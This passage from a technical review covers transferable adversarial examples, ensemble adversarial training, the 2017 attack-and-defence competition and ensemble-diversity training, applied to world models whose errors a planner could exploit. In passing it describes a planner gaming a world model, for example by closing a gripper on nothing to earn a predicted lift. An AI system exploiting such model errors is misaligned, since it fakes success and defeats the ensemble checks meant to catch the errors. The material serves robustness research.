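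A world model could learn a comparable feature from its recordings. Suppose a robot's gripper closes firmly just before almost every successful lift. A model may then predict a lift whenever the gripper closes firmly, and a planner could exploit this by closing the gripper on nothing. Every model trained on those recordings could make the same mistake, which would then be part of the shared error described earlier.

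### Faults of a single network

Not all adversarial examples are of this kind. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed some that fool one network and almost no others. The attack lowers the target network's loss for a chosen wrong label $t$ while also keeping ten other networks, trained from different random weights, on the correct label $y$:

$$\min_{x'} \; L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y).$$

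A standard attack on a ResNet-18 network succeeded on 99.6% of pictures, and 52.1% produced the same wrong label in a freshly trained copy. Nakkiran's attack succeeded on 98.6%, but only 0.8% transferred. A new network also learned nothing useful from the alterations that did not transfer. Trained on the pictures from Nakkiran's attack, with labels shifted as in the earlier experiment, it classified only 2.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on pictures from the standard attack.

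In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They see Nakkiran's result as further evidence for their account of transfer, because the same change to the attack removed both the transfer and the useful information.

The 52.1% rate measures targeted transfer between networks that differ only in their random start, and it rose to 82.5% with a different limit on the alterations. Liu and colleagues found rates of 0 to 4%, but they used networks of different designs and a task with 1,000 classes. In an ensemble, copies of one network trained from different random starts can therefore share specific wrong answers much more often than Liu and colleagues' rates suggest.

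Crawford and colleagues measured how common the two kinds of adversarial example are. They attacked one network and showed the results to four copies trained from other random seeds. Let $\bar f$ be the average output of the four copies and $d$ the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Each altered picture $x'$ gets the score

$$\frac{d\big(\bar f(x),\, \bar f(x')\big)}{\text{average of } d \text{ between unaltered pictures of the two classes}}.$$

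A score near 0 means the alteration hardly affected the copies, so the error is specific to the attacked network. Such an example is called an adversarial bug. A score near 1 means the copies' outputs changed as much as they would for a real picture of the other class.

| Largest change per pixel (scale 0–255) | Accuracy of the attacked network | Successful attacks scoring below 0.01 | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
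|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The weakest attacks mostly exploited faults specific to the network they targeted. Once the attack could change pixels by 8, nearly every success also affected the copies, even though the attack never used them. All of these attacks took 100 steps, so a long search does not always overfit to the network it attacks, although it appeared to in the experiments of Kurakin and colleagues.

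Because Crawford and colleagues define a bug by its failure to affect the copies, the table alone cannot show that features of the data cause transfer. For separate evidence, they applied small random crops, rotations and color changes to the altered pictures. Of the pictures made with a standard attack, 95.1% kept the wrong label, compared with 3.9% of those made with Nakkiran's method. Another 85.7% of the Nakkiran pictures went back to the correct label. Crawford and colleagues add that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum, and that their score is unreliable where training runs differ greatly.

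Sharpness-aware minimization is a training method that favors weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss. With pixel changes of at most 1, it reduced the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.01 from 23.1% to 0.5%. But the smallest alteration that exploited features of the data stayed the same size. A method like this would make each member of an ensemble more reliable without reducing the errors that the members share, so disagreement between members would reveal a smaller proportion of the remaining errors.

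### A theorem about any two accurate classifiers

In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved a result that does not depend on how a network learns. They assume that every image comes from a generator $g$, which turns a list $z$ of $d$ independent random numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, into an image $x = g(z)$. They also assume that the generator is smooth, so that similar lists give similar images. Specifically, two lists a distance $r$ apart give images at most $\omega(r)$ apart, for some function $\omega$.

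Let $f$ and $h$ be two classifiers that disagree on at most a fraction $\delta$ of images, which is guaranteed if each is wrong on at most $\delta/2$. Assume also that $f$ assigns no class to more than a fraction $\tfrac{1}{2} - \delta$ of the images. Theorem 3 then gives a lower bound on the probability that one alteration $v$, of length at most $\eta$, changes the answers of both:

$$P\big(\exists\, v:\ \lVert v\rVert \le \eta,\ f(x+v)\neq f(x),\ h(x+v)\neq h(x)\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\omega^{-1}(\eta)^2/2} - 2\delta.$$

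Here $\omega^{-1}(\eta)$ is the distance between lists that corresponds to an alteration of length $\eta$. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor of $L$ and the attacker may use alterations of length $2L$, then $\omega^{-1}(\eta)$ is 2 and the bound is about $0.83 - 2\delta$. If two classifiers are each wrong on 2.5% of images, then for at least 73% of images a single alteration of this size would change both classifiers' outputs. If $L$ is 1 and images have the same average length as their lists, $2L$ is about a fifth of the length of a typical image when $d$ is 100, and about a fiftieth when $d$ is 10,000.

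The proof uses the fact that, in a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any set that contains at least half of the total probability. By assumption, the lists whose images neither classifier labels "cat" make up at least half of the probability. Most lists whose images both classifiers label "cat" are therefore close to a list whose image neither labels "cat". Because the generator is smooth, the two lists' images are also close together.

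The theorem covers networks with different random initializations, architectures and training data, provided both are accurate. But it concerns changed answers, which are not always wrong. The second image in the proof is one the generator could have produced, and its true class may differ from the first image's. The theorem would hold even for two perfect classifiers, which make no mistakes. The changed answers are shared errors only if the alteration is too small to change the image's true class. The two classifiers may also change to different answers, and an ensemble could detect that disagreement.

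The theorem also leaves most of the observed weakness unexplained. Fawzi and colleagues compared a related bound for single classifiers with real networks on CIFAR-10. The bound implies that for a quarter of the pictures, an alteration of at most 10% of a typical picture's length changes the answer. On two ordinary networks, they found that alterations of about 0.02% were enough, more than 400 times smaller than the bound. Something other than smoothness and high dimensionality must explain why such small alterations work, and features that networks learn from the data are a plausible explanation.

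Applying the theorem to planning would require further assumptions. One could treat a world model as a classifier that labels plans as successes or failures. But failures usually far outnumber successes, and the theorem as stated does not allow one class to be that common. A planner also does not draw its plans from a fixed distribution.

### Sensitive targets and smooth sources

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, asked which properties of two particular models make an attack transfer from one to the other. If the alteration has length $\varepsilon$ and follows the source model's gradient, the target's loss rises by approximately

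$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon \,\lVert \nabla \ell_{\text{target}} \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The length of the target's gradient measures how sensitive the target is to any attack, and the cosine measures how much of the attack carries over. The angle is the same in both directions, but the gradient lengths may differ. This could be one reason why attacks sometimes transfer well from one network to another and poorly in the opposite direction.

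They add a third factor, the variability of the source. If retraining a model on a new sample of data changes its loss greatly, an attack may exploit an irregularity that no other model has. To test these ideas, they trained models to distinguish 8s from 9s, using 5,900 images for the source and 5,900 different ones for the target. For each learning algorithm, they compared a complex version with a simpler one kept smooth during training. The simpler versions resisted attacks better as targets, and attacks made against them transferred better. Training the source on only a fifth of its data made surprisingly little difference.

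The same approximation shows how a joint search differs from transfer. Suppose $J$ models have gradients of equal length $G$, and the cosine between any two gradients is $R$. An attack on one model raises the loss of each of the others by $\varepsilon G R$. An attack that follows the average gradient raises the loss of every model by

$$\varepsilon\, G\, \sqrt{\frac{1 + (J-1)R}{J}}.$$

If $R$ is 0, an attack on one model doesn't transfer to the others, but a joint attack on five models is still about 45% as effective against each one as a separate attack would be. Making the alteration 2.2 times as large makes up the difference, as long as the approximation still holds. If $R$ is 0.5, the joint attack is 77% as effective as a separate one. CEM can likewise combine changes that each mislead a different model, if the plan has enough free parameters.

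### Members that differ in random start, architecture or data

The members of most ensembles differ at least in their random initial weights. If adversarial inputs transfer because of features in the data, members should learn mostly the same features and share the errors that come with them, while errors peculiar to one member should show up as disagreement. Experiments by Nakkiran and by Crawford and colleagues support this for small images, but both used slight alterations of real images. A plan may be far from anything in the recordings. The data constrain the models less for such plans, so members may disagree more about them.

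Mamede, Neto and Sequeira compared the effects of architecture and data in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (September 2026). They trained 60 networks to recognize faces that AI had generated or manipulated, combining six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (earlier training to recognize either objects or faces) and five sets of training images. They altered fake images until one detector classified them as authentic, then tested the images on every other detector. Since a detector has only two possible answers, all detectors that err on a fake give the same wrong answer.

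They used two attacks: AutoAttack, which combines several standard methods, and CW-EOT, which searches for alterations that still work after small random rotations, shifts and noise. For each property, they compared pairs of detectors that had it in common to otherwise similar pairs that did not.

| Property shared by source and target | Increase in transfer, AutoAttack | Increase in transfer, CW-EOT |
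|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 22 points | 13 points |
| Same pretraining | 9 points | 21 points |
| Same training images | 3 points | 19 points |
| Same broad family (convolutional or transformer), different architecture | 4 points | 7 points |

All of these differences were statistically significant, but their ranking depended on the attack. Different architectures helped most against AutoAttack, while different pretraining and training data helped most against CW-EOT. An ensemble that varies only one property may therefore resist one attack well and another poorly. The effect of pretraining also suggests that world models sharing a pretrained image encoder may all inherit its weaknesses, even if they differ in every other way. Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once, so their results do not show how much difference a new random start alone would make.

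Using different data helps only if the differences affect what the models learn. Ilyas and colleagues expect networks trained on separate samples from one source to learn similar non-robust features, and adversarial inputs still transferred between the models that Demontis and colleagues trained on separate samples of 8s and 9s. The data for the five world models of Chua and colleagues differed even less, since each model learned from a random resample of the same recordings. Recordings from another robot, or recordings in which the gripper often closes on nothing, would be more likely to break a misleading pattern. Mistakes in the data, such as a labelling fault that misled one world model, can also affect every ensemble member that learns from them. Changing the architecture may help too. Engstrom and colleagues note that some non-robust features may be learnable only by certain architectures,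 as in the example with the two special pixels.

An attacker who can choose among many candidates may succeed even when the networks differ substantially. On average, an image altered to fool a single other detector fooled the target in 7% of cases with AutoAttack and 20% with CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues then tested 60 or 80 altered versions of each fake image, excluding those made with source detectors that had the target's architecture or had seen all of its manipulated training images. For 64% of the fake images, at least one version fooled the target. Some of the remaining source detectors shared the target's pretraining, however. An attacker would also need to test the versions on the target to know which one to use, as a planner tests its candidates on the members of its ensemble.

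## Training a network on attacks made against other networks

If separately trained networks share many weaknesses, attacks on one network can serve as training material for another. Adversarial training adds altered images, with their correct labels, to the training data so that a network learns to resist them. Ideally, each altered image would be the most harmful one within the permitted size. *Defense That Attacks* writes this goal as

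$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\delta$ for the alteration. Searching for the true maximum at every training step is slow, so researchers who worked with large datasets such as ImageNet first used the single-step attack instead.

### Why a network's own attacks can mislead it

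The single-step attack follows the gradient of the loss at the original photograph, so it works well only if that gradient predicts how the loss changes a little further away. Training lowers the network's loss on the images this attack produces. The network can achieve that by classifying altered images correctly, or by distorting the loss near each photograph so that the gradient there points in a harmless direction. In the second case, called gradient masking, strong attacks still exist but the single step misses them.

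In 2017, Florian Tramèr and several coauthors found gradient masking in an Inception v3 network trained on its own single-step attacks. They attacked this network and an ordinary Inception v3 in three ways, changing each pixel value by at most 16.

| Attack on the network itself | Error rate, ordinary training | Error rate, trained on its own attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
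| Half a step in a random direction, then half a gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The network trained on its own attacks looked robust against the attack used in training. But adding a random half step before the gradient step more than doubled its error rate, and raised it more than taking two gradient steps did. The gradient near the photograph was less useful to the attack than a random direction. A single gradient step reached 19% of a strong attack's loss on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the network trained on its own attacks.

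Tramèr's team also counted perpendicular harmful directions, as in the earlier study. For about 80% of photographs, they found none close to the gradient of the network trained on its own attacks. For most of the others, they found at least 90, which means large regions of harmful alterations remained.

Gradient masking would probably give little protection against CEM, which doesn't use gradients. Adversarial training of world models could also produce masking, which could look like robustness in a test that relies only on gradients.

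### Attacks borrowed from fixed networks

Tramèr's team proposed a remedy called ensemble adversarial training. The researchers first choose one or more trained networks and keep them fixed. While training a new network, they replace half of the images in each batch with single-step adversarial examples made against either the new network or one of the fixed ones. The new network cannot weaken the attacks made against the fixed networks, so it can reduce its loss on those examples only by classifying them better. Despite the method's name, the ensemble only supplies attacks, and a single network makes the final predictions.

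The team trained one Inception v3 with two fixed networks and another with three. They also trained an Inception ResNet v2, a related design, with two. They tested all three models with attacks made against Inception v4 and two ResNets, none of which had been used in the training. Five attack methods, applied to each of these networks separately and to all three jointly, gave 20 transferred attacks. The last column of the table shows the error rate under the most harmful of the 20.

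| Network and training | Error on unaltered photographs | Single-step attack on the network itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, own attacks | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
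| Inception ResNet v2, own attacks | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The networks also make some of these errors on unaltered photographs. Excluding those, the worst transferred attack added 29.2 points of error to the ordinary Inception v3 and 9.2 points to the one trained with three fixed networks. For Inception ResNet v2, the added error fell from 24.8 to 6.8 points. The training also slightly raised the error rate on unaltered photographs.

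Networks trained on attacks made against other networks still did poorly against white-box attacks, which are made against the network itself. They did worse against single-step white-box attacks than networks trained only on their own attacks, because they had seen fewer of these attacks in training. White-box attacks with many steps or a random first step produced error rates similar to the 58.3% and 64.8% measured on the network trained on its own attacks. These white-box results are the closer comparison for a planner, which searches against the world model itself.

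Adding a third fixed network reduced the worst transferred error only from 34.0% to 33.4%. Tramèr's team concluded that most of the benefit came from generating attacks on networks other than the one being trained, and that more varied attacks added little. They also found that attacking the three test networks jointly was no more harmful than attacking them one at a time, unlike in the experiments of Liu and colleagues.

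### What the theorem guarantees

Tramèr's team supported the method with a theorem. Informally, a network that resists the borrowed attacks will also resist a future attack, as long as that attack is not much stronger than, or very different from, the ones used in training. The formal version assumes that the network trains only on borrowed attacks, $N$ images in all, divided equally among the fixed sources. Let $\hat R(h)$ be the average loss of network $h$ on these images and $R^*(h)$ its expected loss under the future attack. With probability at least $1-p$,

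$$\sup_h \big|\hat R(h) - R^*(h)\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{disc} + 2\,\mathcal{R}_N + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p)}{N}}\right).$$

The term $\mathcal{R}_N$ measures how easily networks of this design can fit random labels, and it shrinks as the number of images grows. The condition on future attacks is in the discrepancy, $\mathrm{disc}$. For each source of training attacks, some pair of networks of this design has the largest change in rate of agreement between images from that source and images from the future attack. The discrepancy is the average of these largest changes over the sources. If some pair of networks agrees on 90% of the images from every training source but only 40% of those from the future attack, the discrepancy is at least 0.5, and the theorem guarantees very little.

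A future attack can also be of a different kind from the attacks used in training. Tramèr's team tested a well-known digit classifier that had learned to withstand changes to pixels. Rotating each digit by 20 degrees caused less than 5% error, but rotating the digits and then attacking them reduced the classifier's accuracy to 65%. When the team also changed five random pixels in each image, accuracy fell below 50%.

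The theorem compares networks on a fixed set of possible attacks, chosen independently of the network under test. It doesn't cover a planner such as CEM, which searches against the trained model and would find different plans if the model had different errors.

### The 2017 competition

A 2017 competition organized by Google Brain tested the method against attacks its inventors had not designed. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that the final round had 107 defenses, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted ones. The attack programs could not query the defenses. The organizers used 5,000 secret images and limited changes to 4, 8, 12 or 16 per pixel.

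In the first practice round, the Inception ResNet v2 trained on attacks made against other networks came first among 70 entries, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. Tramèr's team then published the network. Most of the final entries built on it, but attackers could now optimize images against it directly. The organizers included the network, without further protection, as a baseline in the final round.

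| Defense in the final round | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against the most harmful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained denoiser in front of four networks | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding in front of the published network | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Random changes to the image in front of the published network | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Published network alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

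*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the winning defense, an ensemble that cleaned each image, passed it to four networks and averaged their outputs. Two of the four had trained on attacks made against other networks. Despite the averaging, one attack reduced the defense's accuracy to 11.8%.

The average includes many weak attacks, such as targeted ones that rarely transferred. A planner is more like the most harmful attack, because it keeps whichever candidates score best. When defenses are judged by the most harmful attack, the one in 24th place did best, and it still got almost half of the images wrong.

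*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes the winning untargeted attack. It was made against eight networks at once, including the three that Tramèr's team had trained on attacks made against other networks. It combined the eight networks' outputs and took ten steps, each of which kept part of the direction of the previous ones. On average, it fooled the defenses on 78.2% of images. The same team also won the targeted contest, with an average success rate of 40.2%. The team had seen no transfer in its targeted attacks, so it aimed them at published networks that other entrants were likely to use. For every targeted attack in the contest, at least one defense never gave the target label.

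Outside the competition, *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tested a published network from Tramèr's team against DeepFool, a multi-step attack that reduced the network's accuracy to 1.84%. Even so, most of the winning models in a similar contest in 2018 used variants of the team's training method, according to *Guessing Smart* (2018), which cites personal correspondence.

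### Later attacks that transferred better

The strongest transferred attack in the original tests left Inception ResNet v2 with an error rate of 27.0%. Within two years, researchers had found attacks that transferred far better and needed no access to the defended networks. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) noticed that defended networks base their answers on different parts of an image than ordinary networks do. An alteration fitted closely to an ordinary network's gradient may therefore miss the parts that a defended network uses.

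The researchers searched for a single alteration that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image. Computing a gradient for every copy would be slow. But a small shift hardly changes what a convolutional network computes, so they could calculate one gradient and blur it, with nearly the same effect. The resulting alteration is smoother and depends less on the details of the attacked network.

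The table gives success rates against the three networks trained on attacks made against other networks. All the attacks in the table used only ordinary networks as sources. The first four rows come from Dong and colleagues, who allowed changes of up to 16 per pixel, and the last comes from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025).

| Attack | Inception v3, two fixed networks | Inception v3, three fixed networks | Inception ResNet v2 |
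|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, one source network | 15.6% | 14.7% | 7.0% |
| Many steps with blurring, one source network | 46.9% | 47.1% | 37.4% |
| Many steps without blurring, four source networks | 66.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| Many steps with blurring, four source networks | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |
| Multi-scale attack of 2025, two source networks | 89.5% | 90.0% | 82.5% |

Training on single-step attacks from two or three networks did not protect these networks against an attack optimized jointly against four. The 2019 attack also fooled eight defenses an average of 82% of the time, including the denoiser that had won the competition. Smaller changes work less often. *PAR-AdvGAN* (2025) attacked a single ResNet-50 with changes of about 8 to 10 per pixel, and the resulting images fooled the same three networks 25% to 60% of the time.

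The defenses still in use in 2026 differ widely in how much a stronger attack raises their error rates. In the benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues, an adversarially trained network had an error rate of 39.7% under the ordinary ten-step attack and 49.7% under GRA, the stronger attack mentioned earlier. The 2017 denoiser's error rate rose from 5.9% to 73.6% under the same attacks. The trained network's error rate rose much less, but it probably gets many unaltered photographs wrong too, since even the weaker attack left it with almost 40% errors.

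### Whether robust training makes networks more alike

Adversarial training might also change which errors networks share. *Defense That Attacks* tested this with networks trained on many-step attacks against themselves. These attacks are harder to evade by masking the gradient. The study covered 36 architectures. For the transfer tests, the researchers made images against four small networks and tested them on eight larger ones, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each network. The table shows averages over the pairs, and "robust" means adversarially trained.

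| Source of the attack | Network tested | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 64.3% | 48.1% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% |
| Robust | Robust | 64.3% | 13.2% |

Robust networks resisted attacks made against ordinary ones but not attacks made against each other. The researchers suggest that adversarial training leads networks to rely on the same meaningful parts of an image. They mapped which pixels influenced the label of an ostrich photograph and found that a robust network relied on the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. An alteration that damages the head and legs is likely to affect any network that relies on them.

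Architecture still affected how well attacks transferred. Robust convolutional networks averaged 9.0% accuracy on images made against other robust convolutional networks, and 23.8% on images made against a robust transformer.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Attacks from robust sources lowered the accuracy of ordinary and robust networks by about the same amount, 52 and 51 percentage points, so they may be more harmful to every network. The test also went far beyond what the robust networks had trained for, using changes of 16 per pixel when they had trained on changes of at most 2. Even changes of 5, made directly against the robust networks, reduced their accuracy to between 3% and 13%.

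In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) address the second weakness by also testing smaller changes. They argue that a change of 16 can damage an image so much that many networks fail on it, even if they share no specific vulnerability. Their main test allows changes of 4 and uses only photographs that all the compared networks classify correctly. They compare a simple many-step attack with OPS, a recent attack designed to transfer.

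| Largest change per pixel | Attack | Transfer from an ordinary network to other ordinary ones | Transfer between robust networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Simple | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 | OPS | 14.3% | 5.9% |
| 16 | Simple | 6.2% | 37.2% |
| 16 | OPS | 71.9% | 48.5% |

The simple attack transferred better between robust networks at both sizes, but OPS transferred better between ordinary ones. Robust training therefore did not increase the total number of shared errors that a good attack could find. The figures for ordinary networks come from a single source network, a ResNet-50, and another source could give different results. With OPS and changes of 16, images made against an ordinary ConvNeXt-B fooled the other ordinary networks more than 90% of the time.

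The networks may now share a larger proportion of the errors that remain. With changes of 4, the simple attack fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 every time when aimed directly at it, but almost none of those images transferred. Aimed directly at the robust networks, it succeeded on 14% to 42% of images, and the rate of transfer between them was about a fifth of that. In an ensemble, disagreement may therefore reveal a smaller proportion of the remaining errors after robust training, as it does after sharpness-aware minimization.

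The researchers also mapped, for each network, whether brightening each pixel would raise the loss, lower it or hardly change it. These maps were almost unrelated for pairs of ordinary networks but similar for pairs of robust ones. If the gradients themselves follow the same pattern, the approximation given earlier implies that a joint attack loses less strength against several robust networks than against several ordinary ones.

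Earlier results suggest the opposite. Tramèr's team found that attacks made against networks trained on single-step attacks transferred less well, even to ordinary networks. Their Inception v3 trained on attacks borrowed from two fixed networks also resisted attacks made against the version trained with three, although both had learned from some of the same borrowed attacks. Gradient masking may explain the difference, since an attack that follows a misleading gradient is weak against any network. Robustness also seems to make a network less like an ordinary one of the same design. In the 2026 study, images made with the simple attack against an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 in 0.4% of cases, and those made against the robust network fooled the ordinary one in 5.6%.

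Attacks transferred much more often between purifiers, which are programs that try to remove alterations from an image before it reaches a classifier. The researchers optimized images through one purifier and tested them on eight others, again with changes of at most 4. The attack succeeded in 58.0% to 96.2% of cases, depending on the purifier. However, all the systems used the same classifier, and the attacker had full access to it. When the researchers optimized through a simple blurring filter instead, the images fooled the system with DiffPure, one of the stronger purifiers, in only 7.4% of cases. The shared classifier was therefore not enough to make the attack transfer, although it probably helped.

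A final experiment used systems that answer questions about images. They shared a language model and differed only in their image encoder. Images made to fool the ordinary encoder, CLIP, almost never fooled systems with robust encoders. But images made to fool one robust encoder, FARE, fooled a system with another, SimCLIP, 11.6% of the time, nearly as often as images made to fool SimCLIP itself (12.8%). World models with different robust encoders may therefore still share weaknesses, unless their designers also train them to fail on different inputs.

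## Ensembles trained so that their members fail on different inputs

The members of an ordinary ensemble train separately, so nothing in their training discourages them from sharing mistakes. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups tried training the members together, adding a loss term that penalizes some form of similarity between them. Every member then changes in response to the others and contributes to the final answer, whereas in ensemble adversarial training only one network is trained, and the others stay fixed and only supply attacks.

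### Different second choices

An attack on a classifier has to make some wrong label more probable than the correct one. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, therefore trained the members to differ in which wrong labels they assign high probability. If one member's second most probable label for a picture of a dog is "cat" and another's is "frog", a small alteration should be less likely to make both output "cat".

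To measure this, take the probabilities that each member gives to the wrong labels and scale each member's list to length 1. If $V$ is the matrix with these lists as its columns, the diversity is

$$\mathrm{ED} = \det(V^\top V),$$

the squared volume of the box that the lists span. It is 1 if no two members give any probability to the same wrong label, and 0 if two lists are identical. The $J$ members then jointly minimize

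$$\sum_{k=1}^{J} L_k \;-\; \alpha\, H(\bar F) \;-\; \beta \log \mathrm{ED},$$

where $L_k$ is the ordinary classification loss of member $k$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. $H(\bar F)$ is the entropy of the members' average prediction, which grows as the probability spreads over more labels. Pang and colleagues proved that the entropy term is necessary. Without it, the best solution puts all the probability on the correct label, which leaves no second choices to diversify. With three members and ten classes, each member ideally divides its leftover probability among its own three of the nine wrong labels.

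The method adds only about 10% to the training time. It slightly improved the accuracy of an ensemble on CIFAR-10, although the individual members became less accurate. The diversity term applies only to predictions on ordinary training pictures, so members whose second choices differ on an unaltered picture of a dog may still agree on a wrong label once an attack has altered it.

### Different features

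Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, trained on altered pictures instead. They wanted each member to rely on different non-robust features, the easily reversed clues that Ilyas and colleagues described. Suppose $x$ is a picture of a cat and $x_s$ an unrelated picture of a truck, with correct label $y_s$. For member $f_j$, an optimization looks for a picture $z$ that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the truck but produces nearly the same activations as the cat in one of the network's layers, $l$:

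$$x'_j = \arg\min_{z}\; \lVert f_j^{\,l}(z) - f_j^{\,l}(x)\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z - x_s\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

A person still sees a truck, but member $j$ tends to classify the picture as a cat. Every other member $f_i$ then trains to classify it as a truck:

$$\min_{f_i}\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{j\neq i} L\big(f_i(x'_j),\, y_s\big).$$

*Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) calls this sum the "adversarial vulnerability diversity" part of the loss. The original loss also had an ordinary classification part. Yang and colleagues dropped it because the altered truck is so close to the real one that a model that learns to classify the altered truck also learns to classify the real one.

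A member can succeed at this task by using non-robust features that the others don't use. It stays more accurate than it would under adversarial training, which would require it to give up such features altogether. Three small ResNets trained with DVERGE classified 91.3% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary ensemble and 77.2% for one trained on attacks against the whole ensemble. But training with DVERGE took 10.5 hours instead of one.

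### Different gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalized members whose loss gradients, $g_i$ and $g_j$, point in similar directions. Ideally, training would lower the largest cosine among all the pairs, but a maximum is awkward to optimize, so they used a smooth approximation:

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{i} L_i \;+\; \lambda \log \sum_{i<j} \exp\big(\cos(g_i, g_j)\big).$$

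In theory, training members to fail on different inputs could stop a joint attack completely. Five gradients can point so far apart that every pair has a cosine of −0.25. If they have equal lengths, they then cancel out, and no direction raises all five losses at once as long as each loss behaves linearly. The earlier formula for the strength of a joint attack gives zero in this case.

Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, calculated what fraction of directions harm every network when the gradients are less well separated. In the same approximation, half of all directions harm any given network. If the gradients of $J$ networks are at right angles, a fraction $1/2^J$ of directions harms all of them, which is about 3% for five networks. Adam and Speciel expect separately trained networks to have roughly perpendicular gradients already. If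 so, adversarial images should rarely transfer, but they often do, so the angle between the gradients at the original image cannot be the whole explanation.

### Why dissimilar gradients are not enough

A gradient describes how the loss changes very close to an image, but an attack moves the image further. *TRS* (2021) points out that two classifiers can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere even though their class boundaries are arbitrarily close together. For example, two boundaries could zigzag tightly around the same straight line, one rising wherever the other falls. They would meet at right angles almost everywhere along the line, but a change that moves an image well past one boundary would also move it past the other.

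Smoothness rules out such cases. A model is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance between two images, so a small $\beta$ means that the gradient at one image is a good guide to its surroundings. *TRS* proves two bounds on the probability that two $\beta$-smooth models, $F$ and $G$, both classify an image correctly and then both give the attacker's target label after an alteration of length at most $\varepsilon$. The upper bound is

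$$P(\text{targeted transfer}) \;\le\; \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\dfrac{1+S_{\max}}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2},$$

provided the denominator is positive. Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on unaltered images, and $B$ is an upper limit on the length of their gradients. $S_{\max}$ is the largest cosine between their gradients at any image. The smallest loss that either model has for the target label on an unaltered image is $\ell_{\min}$, which is large if both models consider that label very unlikely.

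Suppose the two average losses add up to 0.1, $\ell_{\min}$ is 3, $\varepsilon B$ is 1 and $\beta\varepsilon^2$ is 0.2. If the gradients can be identical, the bound is 12.5%. Making them perpendicular everywhere lowers it to about 9%, and halving their length as well lowers it to about 5%. But if $\beta\varepsilon^2$ is 2.5 and the gradients keep their original length, the denominator is negative even for gradients that are exactly opposite, so the theorem gives no bound.

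The square root in the bound is the relative strength of a joint attack on two models, from the earlier formula. It appears because it is the most that any single direction can align with both gradients. The argument depends only on the length of the alteration, so the bound also covers alterations that an attacker optimizes against both models. However, the bound's constants are extremes over all possible images, so it is probably too weak to certify real networks.

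The lower bound shows when some transfer is unavoidable:

$$P(\text{targeted transfer}) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha) - (\eta_F+\eta_G) - \frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha) + c_F(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\varepsilon} - \frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\varepsilon}\sqrt{2-2S_{\min}}.$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is the attack's failure rate on $F$, the model it targets, and $\eta_F$ and $\eta_G$ are the two models' error rates on unaltered images. The constants $c_F$ and $c_G$ compare the attack's effect on each model's loss with the length of that model's gradient. Only $S_{\min}$, the smallest cosine between the two models' gradients across all images, depends on how the models relate. The bound guarantees more transfer when the gradients are more similar. This guarantee is also weaker for less smooth models, so the angle between their gradients matters less both for guaranteeing transfer and for limiting it.

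The training method in *TRS* therefore adds two penalties for every pair of members:

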